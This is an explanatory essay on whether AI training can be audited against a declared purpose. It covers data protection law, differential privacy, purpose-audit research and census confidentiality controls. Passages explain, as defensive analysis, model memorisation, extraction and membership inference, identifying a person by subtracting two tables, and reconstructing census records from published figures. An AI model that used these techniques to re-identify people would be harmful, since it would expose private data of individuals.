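# Can model training be verifiably confined to a declared purpose?

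## What an auditor of training data would have to show

Under the purpose limitation rule in data protection law, anyone who collects personal data for a stated purpose may not later use it for an incompatible one. The rule is hard to apply to AI training, because training turns the data into a file of numbers that its holder can copy, sell and adapt to new tasks. It is an open legal and technical problem whether an outsider could check that a training run served only its declared purpose.

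Take an invented case. A hospital lends the records of 40,000 patients to a software company, which trains a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, some hours before it sets in. One of the patients hears of this and asks for proof that the company used her record for that and for nothing else. To satisfy her, an auditor would have to establish three facts:

- The run that produced the sepsis model used the lent records and no undeclared data.
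- No other training run, no stray copy and no person used the records.
- The finished model serves to predict sepsis and nothing else.

Any of these can hold while the others fail. An engineer could keep a flawless log of the sepsis run and still train a second model on the same records. The company could also make no further use of the records but license the sepsis model to an insurer that wants to identify frail applicants. Undeclared data matters because it can change what a model can do. If the hospital's billing files were added to the run, the company could have a model that predicts which patients are expensive.

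### How records become weights

A model of this kind is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, copy it and retrain it. The weights start out random. A program feeds in a batch of patient records (heart rates, temperatures, blood tests), the formula returns a probability of sepsis for each patient, and the program compares that with what happened. Suppose the model gave a 30 percent chance of sepsis to a patient who developed it. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, here −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the penalty, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If the model now gives that patient a 32 percent chance, the penalty has dropped to 1.14. The program repeats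 this process batch by batch, for thousands or millions of steps.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe each step as a function, which in slightly simpler notation reads

(θ′, s′) = f(θ, s, d)

where θ stands for the weights before the step, d for the batch of data and s for what the updating method carries over from earlier steps; the primes mark the values afterwards. The patient's record goes in as part of d. What remains of it is the difference it made to θ. Nothing in the formula stands for a purpose.

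In fine-tuning, a developer takes the weights of a trained model and continues training them on a smaller, more specific dataset, usually to fit the model to a particular task. The *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation by the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, treats this as an ordinary stage in building an application. The company could fine-tune the sepsis weights into a model that predicts the cost of a hospital stay. This later training would not use the patient's record, but it would build on whatever the earlier training had extracted from it. A promise not to reuse the records does not rule this out unless it also covers the weights.

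How much the weights record about one person depends on how unusual that person is. Training adjusts the weights only to lower the penalty. Learning a pattern shared by thousands of patients, such as blood pressure falling as lactate rises, lowers the penalty on all their records at once, so the weights come to express it as a general pattern. If a 31-year-old with a rare blood disorder has a fever chart unlike anyone else's, the program can lower the penalty on her record only by fitting the weights to that record in particular, and a model with many weights has room to do so.

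This storing of particular training records in the weights, as opposed to general patterns, is called memorisation. An extraction attack gets a model to reproduce such records, and researchers have done this with real language models. Membership inference is a less ambitious test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If the sepsis model makes unusually confident predictions about the woman with the rare disorder, and far less confident ones about similar charts from another hospital, she has some reason to think it was trained on her chart.

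Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn in this way. Let M be the whole training procedure, including some deliberate randomness. M is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

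In words, no outcome of training is more than e^ε times as likely with her record as without it. Suppose an observer knows every other patient's record and gives even odds that hers was in the data. With ε = 1, seeing the finished weights can multiply those odds by at most e, about 2.72, raising the observer's estimate from 50 percent to no more than 73 percent. An observer who starts at 1 percent ends below 3 percent. Developers usually provide this guarantee by limiting how much any one record can change the weights in a training step and then adding random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

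Differential privacy can hold whatever the model is for. A model that prices insurance can satisfy it as well as one that predicts sepsis. It also limits the evidence available to an auditor, because it restricts what anyone, including a patient, can learn from a model about whether the patient's record was used. Suppose a company trained a forbidden model on that record with ε = 1. If the patient initially thought it 50 percent likely that the record was used, no membership test on that model could justify raising that estimate above 73 percent.

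### Why "nothing else" is the hard part

The sepsis run has a beginning and an end, and its data is a fixed list. An auditor still has to show that the weights came from training on that list. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that a clean dataset proves little by itself, since the developer may have trained on a different one. A company could in principle supply the missing evidence. Liu and Sharma built certificates for language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights that let a verifier check either that a run used a given piece of data or that it did not.

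Even showing that a document was not used in training is possible for a single run, though it takes work. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) needed documents that were not used to train OLMo 2, a language model with openly published training data. It searched all 13 parts of that data, 8.3 tebibytes (about nine trillion bytes), for passages of 40 words or more that also appeared in the candidate documents. The search found 156 overlapping candidates to remove, but it may have missed shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps. This was close to the best case, because every file was open to inspection.

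The patient's "nothing else" is a claim about everything the hospital and the company did, on every machine and with every copy of the data, so an auditor has no complete list to check. One counterexample would refute the claim, but no number of clean logs can prove it, because a company with a perfect certificate for the sepsis run could still have run a second job overnight. Tests on finished models have a similar limit. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) observe that ruling a dataset out has received far less attention than detecting it, and they present a test that rules datasets out using the probabilities a language model gives to words. It worked on all the datasets they tried. But the auditor needs access to the model, and the patient is worried about a model that nobody has told her about.

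One way to show that the list is complete is to account for all the computing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes tamper-proof AI chips that would issue signed receipts for their work, calls this compute accounting. Together, the receipts describe every job, and their total matches the data centre's full capacity, including idle time. That can rule out a huge secret training run, but it protects the patient much less. A hundred chips running for a 30-day month provide 72,000 chip-hours. Receipts for 99 percent of them leave 720 unexplained, more than enough to train a small model on 40,000 records. An engineer could also train that model on an ordinary computer without such a chip. The proposal's stated scope is only the most compute-intensive AI development.

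Another way is to get the data back, which works for paper files but not for digital ones. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare encryption to locking a document in a safe. Returning the safe unopened proves that the recipient can no longer read the document. But someone who deletes a digital file may have kept an identical copy. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) notes that a deletion certificate can therefore convince the owner at most that one copy is gone. Broadbent and Islam show that quantum states, which generally cannot be copied, do allow a proof of deletion. However, their scheme protects a message that the recipient has not yet been able to read. A company that trains on records has to read them or compute on them in encrypted form, and Broadbent and Islam leave computing on encrypted data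 to future work.

In practice, the owners of data rely on licences and terms of use, and *Catch-Only-One* (2025) calls the enforcement of purpose limitation "rarely satisfactory once data is released". Owners can instead keep the data in a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment that confidential data may not leave, and require the company to work there. The auditor must still show that the data was not used for another purpose, but only has to account for what happened inside the enclave and what came out of it, rather than for everything the company did anywhere.

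### How precise a declared purpose has to be

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out purpose limitation in Article 5(1)(b). Organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 5(2) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to be able to demonstrate compliance. The law therefore already places the burden of proof on the controller, as the patient wants.

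But she is asking for more than the GDPR gives her. "For this and nothing else" is an only-for rule, which allows only the listed purposes. Article 5(1)(b) forbids only incompatible purposes, and it exempts scientific or historical research, statistics and archiving in the public interest, subject to safeguards. A study of kidney failure using the same records would break her rule but could still comply with purpose limitation.

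The United Kingdom's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* gained an Article 8A in 2025 that lists which new purposes count as compatible. The list includes statistics, and it includes research unless the organisation collected the data on the basis of consent. It also includes demonstrating compliance with Article 5(1), which is sensible because auditing the patient's record is itself a further use of it. The presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, has proposed wording under which research would need no separate compatibility test. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the wider reform in October 2026, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. The 2016 text therefore still applies in the EU.

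All of this requires a purpose precise enough that something could be incompatible with it. That is easy when a system has one known use. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, accepts that the purpose of developing such a system follows from its use, as it would for the sepsis predictor. General-purpose models are harder because their developers cannot list every future application. CNIL asks these developers to name both the type of system and the capabilities they can reasonably foresee. It rejects "development of a generative AI model" because that names no capabilities. One wording it accepts is the development of a large language model able to answer questions, generate text (including emails, reports and computer code), translate, summarise, correct and classify text, and analyse feelings, though this list ends with "etc."

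If the hospital had declared CNIL's formula instead, it is hard to think of a use of the records in a language model that would fail an audit. Drafting an insurer's refusal letters is text generation, and sorting patients by expected cost is classification. An audit of purpose checks whether every actual use is permitted, so when the permitted uses include nearly everything a language model can do, the company would pass with almost any use. CNIL's formula does exclude some systems, such as one that identifies speakers by voice. CNIL also recommends, but does not require, that developers state which functions they have excluded by design, which would give an auditor specific violations to look for.

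In its consultation text, the ICO leans towards narrower declarations. It warns that a developer relying on a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" will struggle to explain why it needs particular personal data. It treats building a model and building an application on that model as separate purposes. It also expects a developer who reuses the data to train another model to check again whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

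However, precise wording may not restrain companies much. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, describe specifying a purpose as largely an exercise in "skilled legal drafting". They note that European guidance rejects "improving user experience" as too vague, yet a video service that wrote "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely satisfy it, perhaps without changing anything it does. They think the compatibility requirement is a stronger constraint because it binds a company to the wording it chose. For example, a shop that collects addresses for billing cannot use them to recommend products by location. But they found "virtually no means" of checking whether companies' stated purposes match their practice.

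A narrow declaration would help the patient with two of her three facts. From it, the auditor can learn which data belongs in the run and which other uses of the records to look for. It would help less with the finished model, even if data protection law still applied to the weights. The sepsis model calculates a risk from vital signs, and the calculation is the same whether a nurse uses the result to start antibiotics or an insurer uses it to reject an applicant. The chip proposal has the same limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a device searching for software flaws cannot determine whether its user intends to repair or exploit them. Hardware can separate permitted from forbidden uses only if their computations differ. Otherwise, the auditor needs evidence about the people who act on the result.

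## Can an auditor tell which purpose an action served? A formal test from 2012 and 2013

Hospital software can log that a doctor opened a patient's file at 14:05, but the entry looks the same whether the doctor was treating the patient or being nosy. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing worked out what an auditor can and cannot infer about purpose from such a log.

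The test starts from two kinds of rule. One forbids a named purpose, as in Yahoo's promise not to use the content of its customers' emails for marketing. The other allows only listed purposes. For example, HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets hospitals use medical records without the patient's authorisation only for purposes such as treatment and billing. Under either rule, the auditor has to decide whether an action was for a named purpose. If it was, the action breaks a rule like Yahoo's but complies with one like HIPAA's.

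### Purpose as part of a plan

Tschantz, Datta and Wing hold that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to satisfy that purpose as well as possible. A scan ordered to reach a diagnosis was therefore for diagnosis even if it showed nothing. A step that adds nothing to the plan does not count, so if an X-ray already makes the diagnosis obvious and a second opinion would not improve it, sending the X-ray to a specialist was not for diagnosis. Earlier enforcement methods relied on someone's intuition to label actions with purposes, and several seem to have assumed that an action is for a purpose only if it furthers that purpose.

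To see whether people use the word this way, they surveyed 207 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 20 who got basic facts about the scenarios wrong, leaving 187. Each participant read four versions of a story about a hospital case worker who shared a patient's record with an outside specialist. A rule allowed this only for treatment. The versions differed in whether the case worker's sole goal was to treat the patient or to save the hospital money, and in whether the treatment worked.

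When the goal was treatment, 97 percent said the case worker had obeyed the rule in the version where the treatment worked, and 95 percent said so in the version where it failed. When the goal was saving money, 71 percent said the case worker had broken the rule even though the treatment worked. The outcome mattered a little, since 24 percent accepted the money-saving referral when the patient got better and 17 percent when she did not. The survey is good evidence that people judge purpose by the plan when they know the plan. But every version of the story stated the plan, which may have prompted people to think about it. No real log includes such a statement.

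### The advertising example

The 2012 test dealt with visible actions. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extended it to the use of information, which an auditor cannot observe directly. In the paper's example, an advertising network has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. The network may look up a visitor's record for other reasons and receive the gender with it, so an auditor cannot tell from access alone whether the network used the gender.

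They model the network's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. The model lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each new state, and what the agent observes afterwards. The agent does not know the true state, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states and updates them as it observes more. A numerical reward measures how well each action serves the purpose in each state, and later rewards count for less. The best strategy has the highest expected total reward. The purpose enters the model only through the rewards.

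In the example, women and men are equally likely to visit, and the network can choose among three advertisements:

| Advertisement | Reward if the visitor is a woman | Reward if the visitor is a man | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Looking up the visitor takes one step and earns no reward, and each step of delay multiplies later rewards by 0.9. A network that uses gender looks up the visitor first, then shows advertisement 1 to a woman or advertisement 3 to a man. If the database has the visitor's gender, this earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

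A network that keeps its promise has to plan as though it did not know the visitor's gender and could not find out. To model this, the auditor treats any two observations that differ only in gender as the same and recalculates the best plan. Advertisement 2 now gives the highest reward, 7, compared with an average of 6 for the others. Looking up the visitor first would delay the reward and reduce it to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the network should immediately show advertisement 2 to everyone.

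Suppose the log shows that the network looked up a visitor, found she was a woman and showed her advertisement 1. A network ignoring gender would have expected 6 from that advertisement and 7 from another, so the log is inconsistent with the promise. In this model, even the look-up counts against the network. If the log shows only that the network displayed advertisement 2, the auditor has nothing to object to, even though the network might have chosen it because the advertiser paid a kickback.

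The auditor also has to decide what counts as gender information. Suppose women's records are much more likely than men's to leave the gender blank. A blank then makes it more likely that the visitor is a woman, and a network might use that to show advertisement 1 to visitors whose gender is blank. That would break a rule against using the gender entry in any way, but not a rule that only forbids distinguishing "female" from "male" in the file.

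### What the audit can prove

Under the cognitive definition of obeying the rule, the network complies if it chose its strategy by finding the best plan in the model that ignores gender. Under the behaviourist definition, it complies if its recorded actions match some strategy that is best in that model, however it chose them. A network that showed advertisement 2 for the kickback complies under the behaviourist definition but not the cognitive one.

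The audit algorithm uses the behaviourist definition. For each action in the log, it compares the action's expected reward, in the model that ignores gender, with the highest expected reward available at that point. These models are hard to solve exactly, so the algorithm uses upper and lower bounds on the rewards. It reports a violation only when the upper bound for the action taken is below the lower bound for the best action.

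Tschantz and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that if it reports a violation, the agent did not follow a best strategy for the allowed purpose without the forbidden information, and so failed both definitions. They also prove a qualified form of completeness for the behaviourist definition. If the algorithm could solve the model exactly, a clean result would mean that the agent complied in that sense, but no general method exists for solving some models exactly. Completeness is impossible for the cognitive definition because the honest network and the one taking kickbacks can leave the same log.

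The network can pass the test and still make some use of gender. Suppose advertisement 2 comes in two equally good versions, and the network has to look up each visitor before showing either. It could show one version to women and the other to men, revealing each visitor's gender to an outsider who sees only the advertisements. Each choice is among the best available, so the algorithm reports no violation. An auditor could detect this by comparing the versions shown to many women and many men.

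A reported violation also needs careful interpretation. The agent may have had another purpose, used forbidden information, understood its situation differently, or planned badly, since people rarely find the best possible plan. Someone also has to build the model, which requires estimating quantities such as how much reading a patient's record improves her treatment. Computing time was a smaller obstacle. On a laptop in 2012, one audit took up to 27 seconds for a model with 1,088 states and up to 70 minutes for one with 16,250.

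The 2012 paper applies the test to an only-for rule, under which a physician may send X-rays to his own private practice only for treatment. In the model, nine in ten X-rays give a diagnosis immediately, and the practice's analysis succeeds on 80 percent of the rest. If he sent an X-ray that was already clear, he delayed the diagnosis needlessly, and the auditor has found a violation. If he sent an unclear one, he did what treatment required, but a physician who wanted the fee would have done the same, so he has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability". With a longer log, the auditor could detect a physician who cared only about fees, because he would send the clear X-rays too. The auditor still couldn't detect one who enjoyed the fee but sent only the X-rays that needed analysis.

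A log can therefore prove a violation of an only-for rule, but they consider proving compliance "practically impossible" in any realistic case. With a rule against one named purpose, a log can prove compliance but not a violation. If no plan for profit could have produced the log, the physician did not refer for profit. Otherwise, the auditor cannot tell. The patient in the sepsis example wanted proof that the company had kept an only-for rule, which a log cannot give her. An auditor can test other purposes one by one, and in a hospital the list may be short (treatment, billing, research, training staff), but in general it is endless.

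### Purpose as a business process

In *On Purpose and by Necessity*, Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt equate a purpose with a business process, the series of steps by which an organisation gets something done. This avoids the question of motive. Their example, an online shop, has four processes: registering customers, selling goods, mass marketing and targeted marketing. For each process they list the data it collects and the data it uses.

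A program can use these lists to compare every use of data with the privacy policy. If mass marketing uses customers' addresses, for example, the policy has to mention it. The program can also find data that the shop collects but never uses. If the shop had no targeted marketing, nothing would use its stored order histories, and it would have no grounds for keeping them. Finally, the program can work out when the shop must delete data. Once a customer withdraws consent to marketing, no process that can still start uses her marketing profile, so the shop has to delete it.

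All this assumes that the shop's software does what the lists describe. No program can check that for all software, so auditors have to approximate. The lists also don't show what a message is for, since a tool that emails every customer can send a delivery warning, an advertisement or a political appeal. Basin and colleagues would have a manager confirm that a message sent as an advertisement really is one.

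In *Multiparty Session Types for GDPR Purpose Compliance*, Vanezi, Kouzapas and Philippou (2026) specify the permitted steps more precisely. They write a purpose as a protocol that fixes who may send, store or read which data, and in what order. In their hospital example, a nurse reads a patient's symptoms and then either orders a laboratory test or passes the case to a doctor. The paper gives a check and proves that a model of the system that passes it cannot depart from the protocol when the model runs.

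Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses software to enforce purpose rules on live data. Meta (2024) explains the system, Policy Zones, with a made-up rule that banana data may be used for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. Engineers label the data, and the software blocks any flow to a place without the right label. By 2025, Meta was using the system at scale for batch processing, which handles large amounts of stored data at a time (Meta, 2025). The software enforces the rule reliably only if the engineers correctly judge which flows count as making smoothies.

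These methods can show that data stayed within approved steps, without a model of anyone's motives. But someone who follows every approved step for a hidden reason will pass. With the planning test, an auditor can at least check whether a step made sense for the declared purpose.

### Applied to a training run

Neither the planning papers nor Basin and colleagues discuss AI training, so any conclusion about the sepsis model is an inference from their accounts. The purpose of training is harder to determine because one run can easily serve two aims at once.

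Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, had already found a problem with people who pursue two purposes together. A man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He would rather drive, but he can attend both only by flying. An auditor might ask whether he would have taken each flight for only one of the events. He would not, so each flight was for both purposes, and the conference would seem to have to reimburse his flight to New York. They found this counterintuitive and left it unresolved.

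Now suppose the company wants a good sepsis model but also privately plans to license the weights to an insurer. Its overall reward for a training run could be written as

w × (value for sepsis care) + (1 − w) × (value to the insurer)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the importance it gives to sepsis. An honest company has w = 1. If the run that is best for sepsis is also best for the insurer, it has the highest total whatever w is. The honest company and the other one could then load the same records, take the same training steps and save the same weights. Their logs would be identical down to the last number, and a perfect certificate of how the run was done would fit both.

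If the two aims call for different training runs, the log may reveal that the company is pursuing the undeclared one. For example, the company might add patients' postcodes, which help an insurer set prices but don't help predict sepsis. An auditor could retrain the model without postcodes and find that it predicts sepsis just as accurately. But the company could reply that it had hoped postcodes would help, and on the planning account an honest attempt that fails is still for the purpose.

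The auditor would also struggle to identify the best sepsis run. Developers find good settings largely by trial and error, so a strange choice may be a mistake. Several runs may produce models that predict sepsis about equally well but differ in other ways. The company could keep whichever suited the insurer, much as the advertising network chose between two equally good versions of an advertisement.

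Inspecting the finished weights can show what information a model uses. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and Ko, 2017) presents a method for finding where a trained model relies on a stand-in for protected information. The method could reveal that the sepsis model had in effect worked out patients' incomes. An outside judge would still have to decide whether that use was inappropriate, and the method does not show whom the company plans to sell to.

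Tschantz and colleagues take some comfort that an agent who passes the audit is at least doing the right things, even if perhaps for the wrong reasons. That is reasonable for the physician with the unclear X-ray, whose patient needed the analysis anyway. It is less reassuring for training, because the company still has the weights after the run. The insurer's licence would be a separate act, perhaps a year later, so the log of the run would not contain it.

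Tschantz and colleagues argue in their 2011 report that because motives can be hidden, rules against conflicts of interest are justified even when they are inefficient. A hospital can forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. For the sepsis model, the hospital could keep the weights on its own computers and give the company no copy. An auditor could then check who has access to the weights without working out why the company wanted to train the model.

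## Statistical agencies: confidential data for statistical use only

Statistical agencies already keep confidential data on computers they control and let outsiders work on it there, as the hospital could do with the sepsis model. The largest statistical agency in the United States is the Census Bureau, which counts the population every ten years and surveys households and businesses in between. The law requires people to answer the census, and in return the government promises to use their answers only for statistics.

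Section 9 of *Title 13*, the law that governs the Census Bureau, forbids staff to use the information they collect for "any purpose other than the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". They may not publish anything that identifies a person or business, and only sworn staff may see individual answers. Sworn staff who disclose such information face up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both.

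A second statute, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), covers data that people give to any federal agency for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality. Under Counsel Stack's text of *44 U.S.C. § 3572*, agencies may use such data only for statistical purposes. FindLaw's *44 U.S.C. § 3561* defines these purposes as describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying the people or organisations in them, and developing methods and resources that support this work. A model that sorts job descriptions into official occupation codes would therefore seem to qualify, but using a person's record to decide their taxes, their benefits or whether to prosecute them would not.

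Statistical use is easier to police than most purposes because it partly describes what the result must look like. An inspector can distinguish a table of average earnings by state, which describes groups, from a list of people who under-reported their income without knowing why either was made. The planning test, by contrast, needed a model of what the agent was trying to achieve.

However, inspecting what the agency publishes would not catch an official who looks up a neighbour's answers. The rule also stops applying at publication. Anyone may use a published table for any purpose, so an insurer can use one to set prices by neighbourhood. The Bureau promises only that its own use of the records is statistical, which is less than the sepsis patient wanted.

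### One project, from proposal to release

Outside researchers can work with the Bureau's confidential records in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, which are secure facilities, mostly at universities. Suppose an economist wants to know whether long commutes cause new parents to stop working. The public survey files do not show precisely where people live, so she needs the confidential ones.

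A researcher begins by sending a two- or three-page outline to the local centre's administrator, then submits a full proposal through a government website. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), the proposal should name every dataset and year, explain why public data will not do, write out the equations she plans to estimate and describe the results she hopes to take away. The project may not have a purpose that is, or could be perceived as, regulatory or commercial. The review criteria on OMB.report also require the use to fit the privacy notices people saw when they gave the data.

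She also has to show that the project's "predominant purpose" is to benefit the Bureau's own programmes. Outsiders may see the records only if they are temporary staff helping with the Bureau's work, so by law she must do some of that work. She might offer to assess how accurately people report their journey times. Her main aim may be to publish in a good journal, which the rules allow, and the guidelines include a question about which journals she is aiming at. Reviewers judge whether the promised benefit is credible, not which aim matters more to her. She has to deliver at least one technical report to the Bureau. If she wanted federal tax information, she would need to offer two kinds of benefit, and the tax authority would also review the proposal.

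Once the Bureau approves the project, the researcher applies for Special Sworn Status. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* lists a background investigation, fingerprinting and an oath of confidentiality among the requirements. She must live in the United States and have lived there for at least three of the past five years. Once she has this status, she is an unpaid employee of the Bureau and subject to the penalties for disclosure, according to slides by Georgetown FSRDC (2019).

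The slides describe a room with a camera and computers that have no internet access. Researchers may not bring electronic devices into it. The centres hold no names or Social Security numbers, and if researchers want to link their own data to the Bureau's person by person, the Bureau's staff do it and replace the identities with codes. A typical project lasts three to five years. Until officials clear a result, researchers may not discuss it outside the secure facility, even with colleagues on the same project.

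When she has results, she asks for their release. According to the FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024), she submits the results, the programs that produced them and the number of people behind each figure. The local administrator checks the request, and a specialist officer at headquarters then approves it or passes it to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board. She should allow at least eight weeks. The officers refuse results that fall outside the approved topic, so they would refuse a table of earnings by religion even if it identified nobody. If they approve the results, she receives the files electronically, with an approval number to print in her article.

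This checks purpose more thoroughly than anything in the sepsis example. Reviewers have her declared question in writing before she sees a record, and they can compare it with each result she tries to take out. But this process doesn't show them her unsuccessful analyses or what she remembers from reading the records.

### What each control takes on trust

Many enclaves organise their controls under a framework called the Five Safes, which Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, list as safe projects, people, settings, data and outputs. Applied to the economist, the controls look like this:

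| Control | What the agency can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | The question, datasets and methods in her proposal | That she has no other use for what she learns |
| Safe people | Her background, training and oath | That she will keep the oath |
| Safe settings | Devices, internet access and who enters the room | That she carries nothing out in her head |
| Safe data | That the files contain no names and only what she needs | That she will not try to recognise anyone from the remaining details |
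| Safe outputs | The counts behind each result and its overlap with earlier ones | That she has declared every related release she knows of |

Agencies usually offer several tiers of access and do not apply all of these controls to every file. Anyone can download a public file, which is the lowest tier. The agency protects it by removing detail before release, but cannot control how it is used afterwards. A licensed file is more detailed, and the researcher keeps it on her institution's computers under a contract. The agency can inspect her office but cannot rule out a second copy.

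With remote execution, the researcher submits a program, the agency runs it on the confidential data, and she receives only the checked results. An auditor can get an unusually complete account of how she used the data, because every use is a program on the agency's server. But she has a reason to cheat that a researcher inside an enclave doesn't. She can't read the records directly, so she might try to extract one by hiding it in an apparently ordinary result. Ritchie and colleagues consider this a theoretical risk, because the code needed to do it has no honest statistical use and is easy to spot.

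The enclave is the strictest tier in most respects, but its users see the records themselves. This improves the research, because the economist can notice an odd value and find out what caused it. It also makes the agency's account of what she did less complete.

### Two harmless tables that reveal one person

The rules that officers apply to results are mostly arithmetic, and the simplest is a minimum count. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023), a handbook for researchers, requires any figure to be based on at least three people or firms. If a total covered only two firms, each could subtract its own contribution to find the other's. For figures that use tax data, the minimum rises as the area gets smaller. Business figures must cover at least three firms nationally, 10 for a state and 100 for a ZIP code.

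Combining three firms in a total does not always hide each firm's figure. Suppose the country has three makers of church organs, with payrolls of $60 million, $35 million and $4 million. The second-largest firm could subtract its own $35 million from the published total of $99 million and learn that the other two pay $64 million between them. If it guessed that the largest pays all of that, its guess would be only about 7 percent too high.

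A dominance rule catches such cases. Let X be the total and x₁ and x₂ the two largest contributions. The Bureau may release the total only if

X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the small firms' contribution, which equals the error in the second firm's guess. The Bureau keeps the real value of p secret, but if p were 10, for example, the small firms would need to contribute at least $6 million together, so this total fails. If they paid $12 million, the second firm's guess would be 20 percent too high and the total would pass.

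Output checking is difficult because both rules apply to one figure at a time, but figures can be combined. Suppose a confidential file covers all 40 harbour pilots in one state, 39 of them men. One table gives the average earnings of all the pilots as $180,000, and another gives the average for the men as $177,000. Each figure describes a large enough group. But 40 × $180,000 is $7,200,000 and 39 × $177,000 is $6,903,000, so the only woman, whose identity everyone in the port knows, earned $297,000.

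The handbook calls the group left over after such a subtraction an implicit sample. A researcher who wants the same estimate for a group and for part of it also has to count the people in the remainder, which here is one person. Rounding helps a little, because the Bureau would round both 39 and 40 to 40 and would round averages to four significant digits. But an outsider who knew how many pilots there were could still work out the woman's earnings to within about $4,000.

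Subtraction also works across projects, so the economist has to look for overlaps with her own earlier results, with published tables and with other people's research. The handbook says, however, that knowing all the earlier output from a sample may be "difficult if not impossible". An officer can verify every overlap she reports without knowing whether the list is complete, which is a smaller version of the patient's "nothing else" problem.

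The Bureau therefore also limits the number of estimates. Officers must send a request to the Disclosure Review Board once a project has taken more than 5,000 estimates from the same sample, or more than one estimate for every 30 people or firms in it. Regressions are usually easier to release than tables. For example, a coefficient showing how an extra hour of commuting changes the chance of leaving work summarises everyone in the sample. Adding one person changes every coefficient a little, which makes subtraction useless. However, a regression with only one or two yes-or-no variables can amount to a table.

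### The law changed after the data was in

These controls depend on the purpose staying fixed, and it changed during the Second World War. President Roosevelt had promised in his proclamation of the 1940 census that nobody would be harmed by answering. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which allowed the Secretary of Commerce to give census information to other agencies for use in the war, despite the earlier confidentiality rule.

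The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson found evidence in government archives that the Treasury Secretary asked in August 1943 for information about people of Japanese ancestry living in the Washington area. About a week later the Census Bureau supplied the names, addresses and other details of 79 people. The power to make such releases ended in 1947.

An auditor with a perfect log of the Census Bureau's files in 1943 would have found the release but would have had to record it as lawful, because Congress had added a new purpose after people gave their answers. No access control can prevent Congress from doing this while the agency still holds the names. A public log would at least have told people about the release sooner than 2007, when Seltzer and Anderson published their evidence of it.

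They had earlier documented that, in the months after Pearl Harbor, the Bureau also gave the Army tables showing where Japanese Americans lived on the West Coast, in some cities block by block. The Army used them in planning the removal of more than 110,000 people to camps. Like ordinary statistics, the tables described groups and named nobody. A check for individual records would have found nothing wrong, because the harm came from what the Army did with the tables. Output checking protects people from being identified in a table, but it was not designed to protect the group the table describes.

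### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

One subtraction was enough to expose the harbour pilots' data. With enough tables, an attacker can treat each published number as an equation and solve for individual people's data. For example, if a block has three residents with a median age of 30 and an average age of 44, their ages add up to 132, so the ages of the youngest and oldest add up to 102. If another table shows one child under five, the oldest resident is between 98 and 102. A few more tables may leave only one possible set of ages.

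The Bureau tried this on its own 2010 census, which had counted 308.7 million people. It had protected the published tables mainly by swapping some households' records between areas. The team used about 6.2 billion published numbers, or 20 per person, to work out each resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. For 46 percent of the population, the reconstructed record exactly matched one in the confidential file.

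Those records had no names. To add them, the team linked the records to commercial files of names, addresses, ages and sexes. This suggested identities for 138 million people. When the Bureau checked these against its confidential records, 52 million were correct, or 17 percent of the population. The National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2023) reports that the simulated attack used four commercial datasets and that the Bureau regarded the result as a lower bound.

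Even basic census answers such as age, sex and race can reveal private information. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* cites research showing that someone could identify transgender teenagers by using neighbourhood and age to link records across two censuses and finding those whose reported sex had changed.

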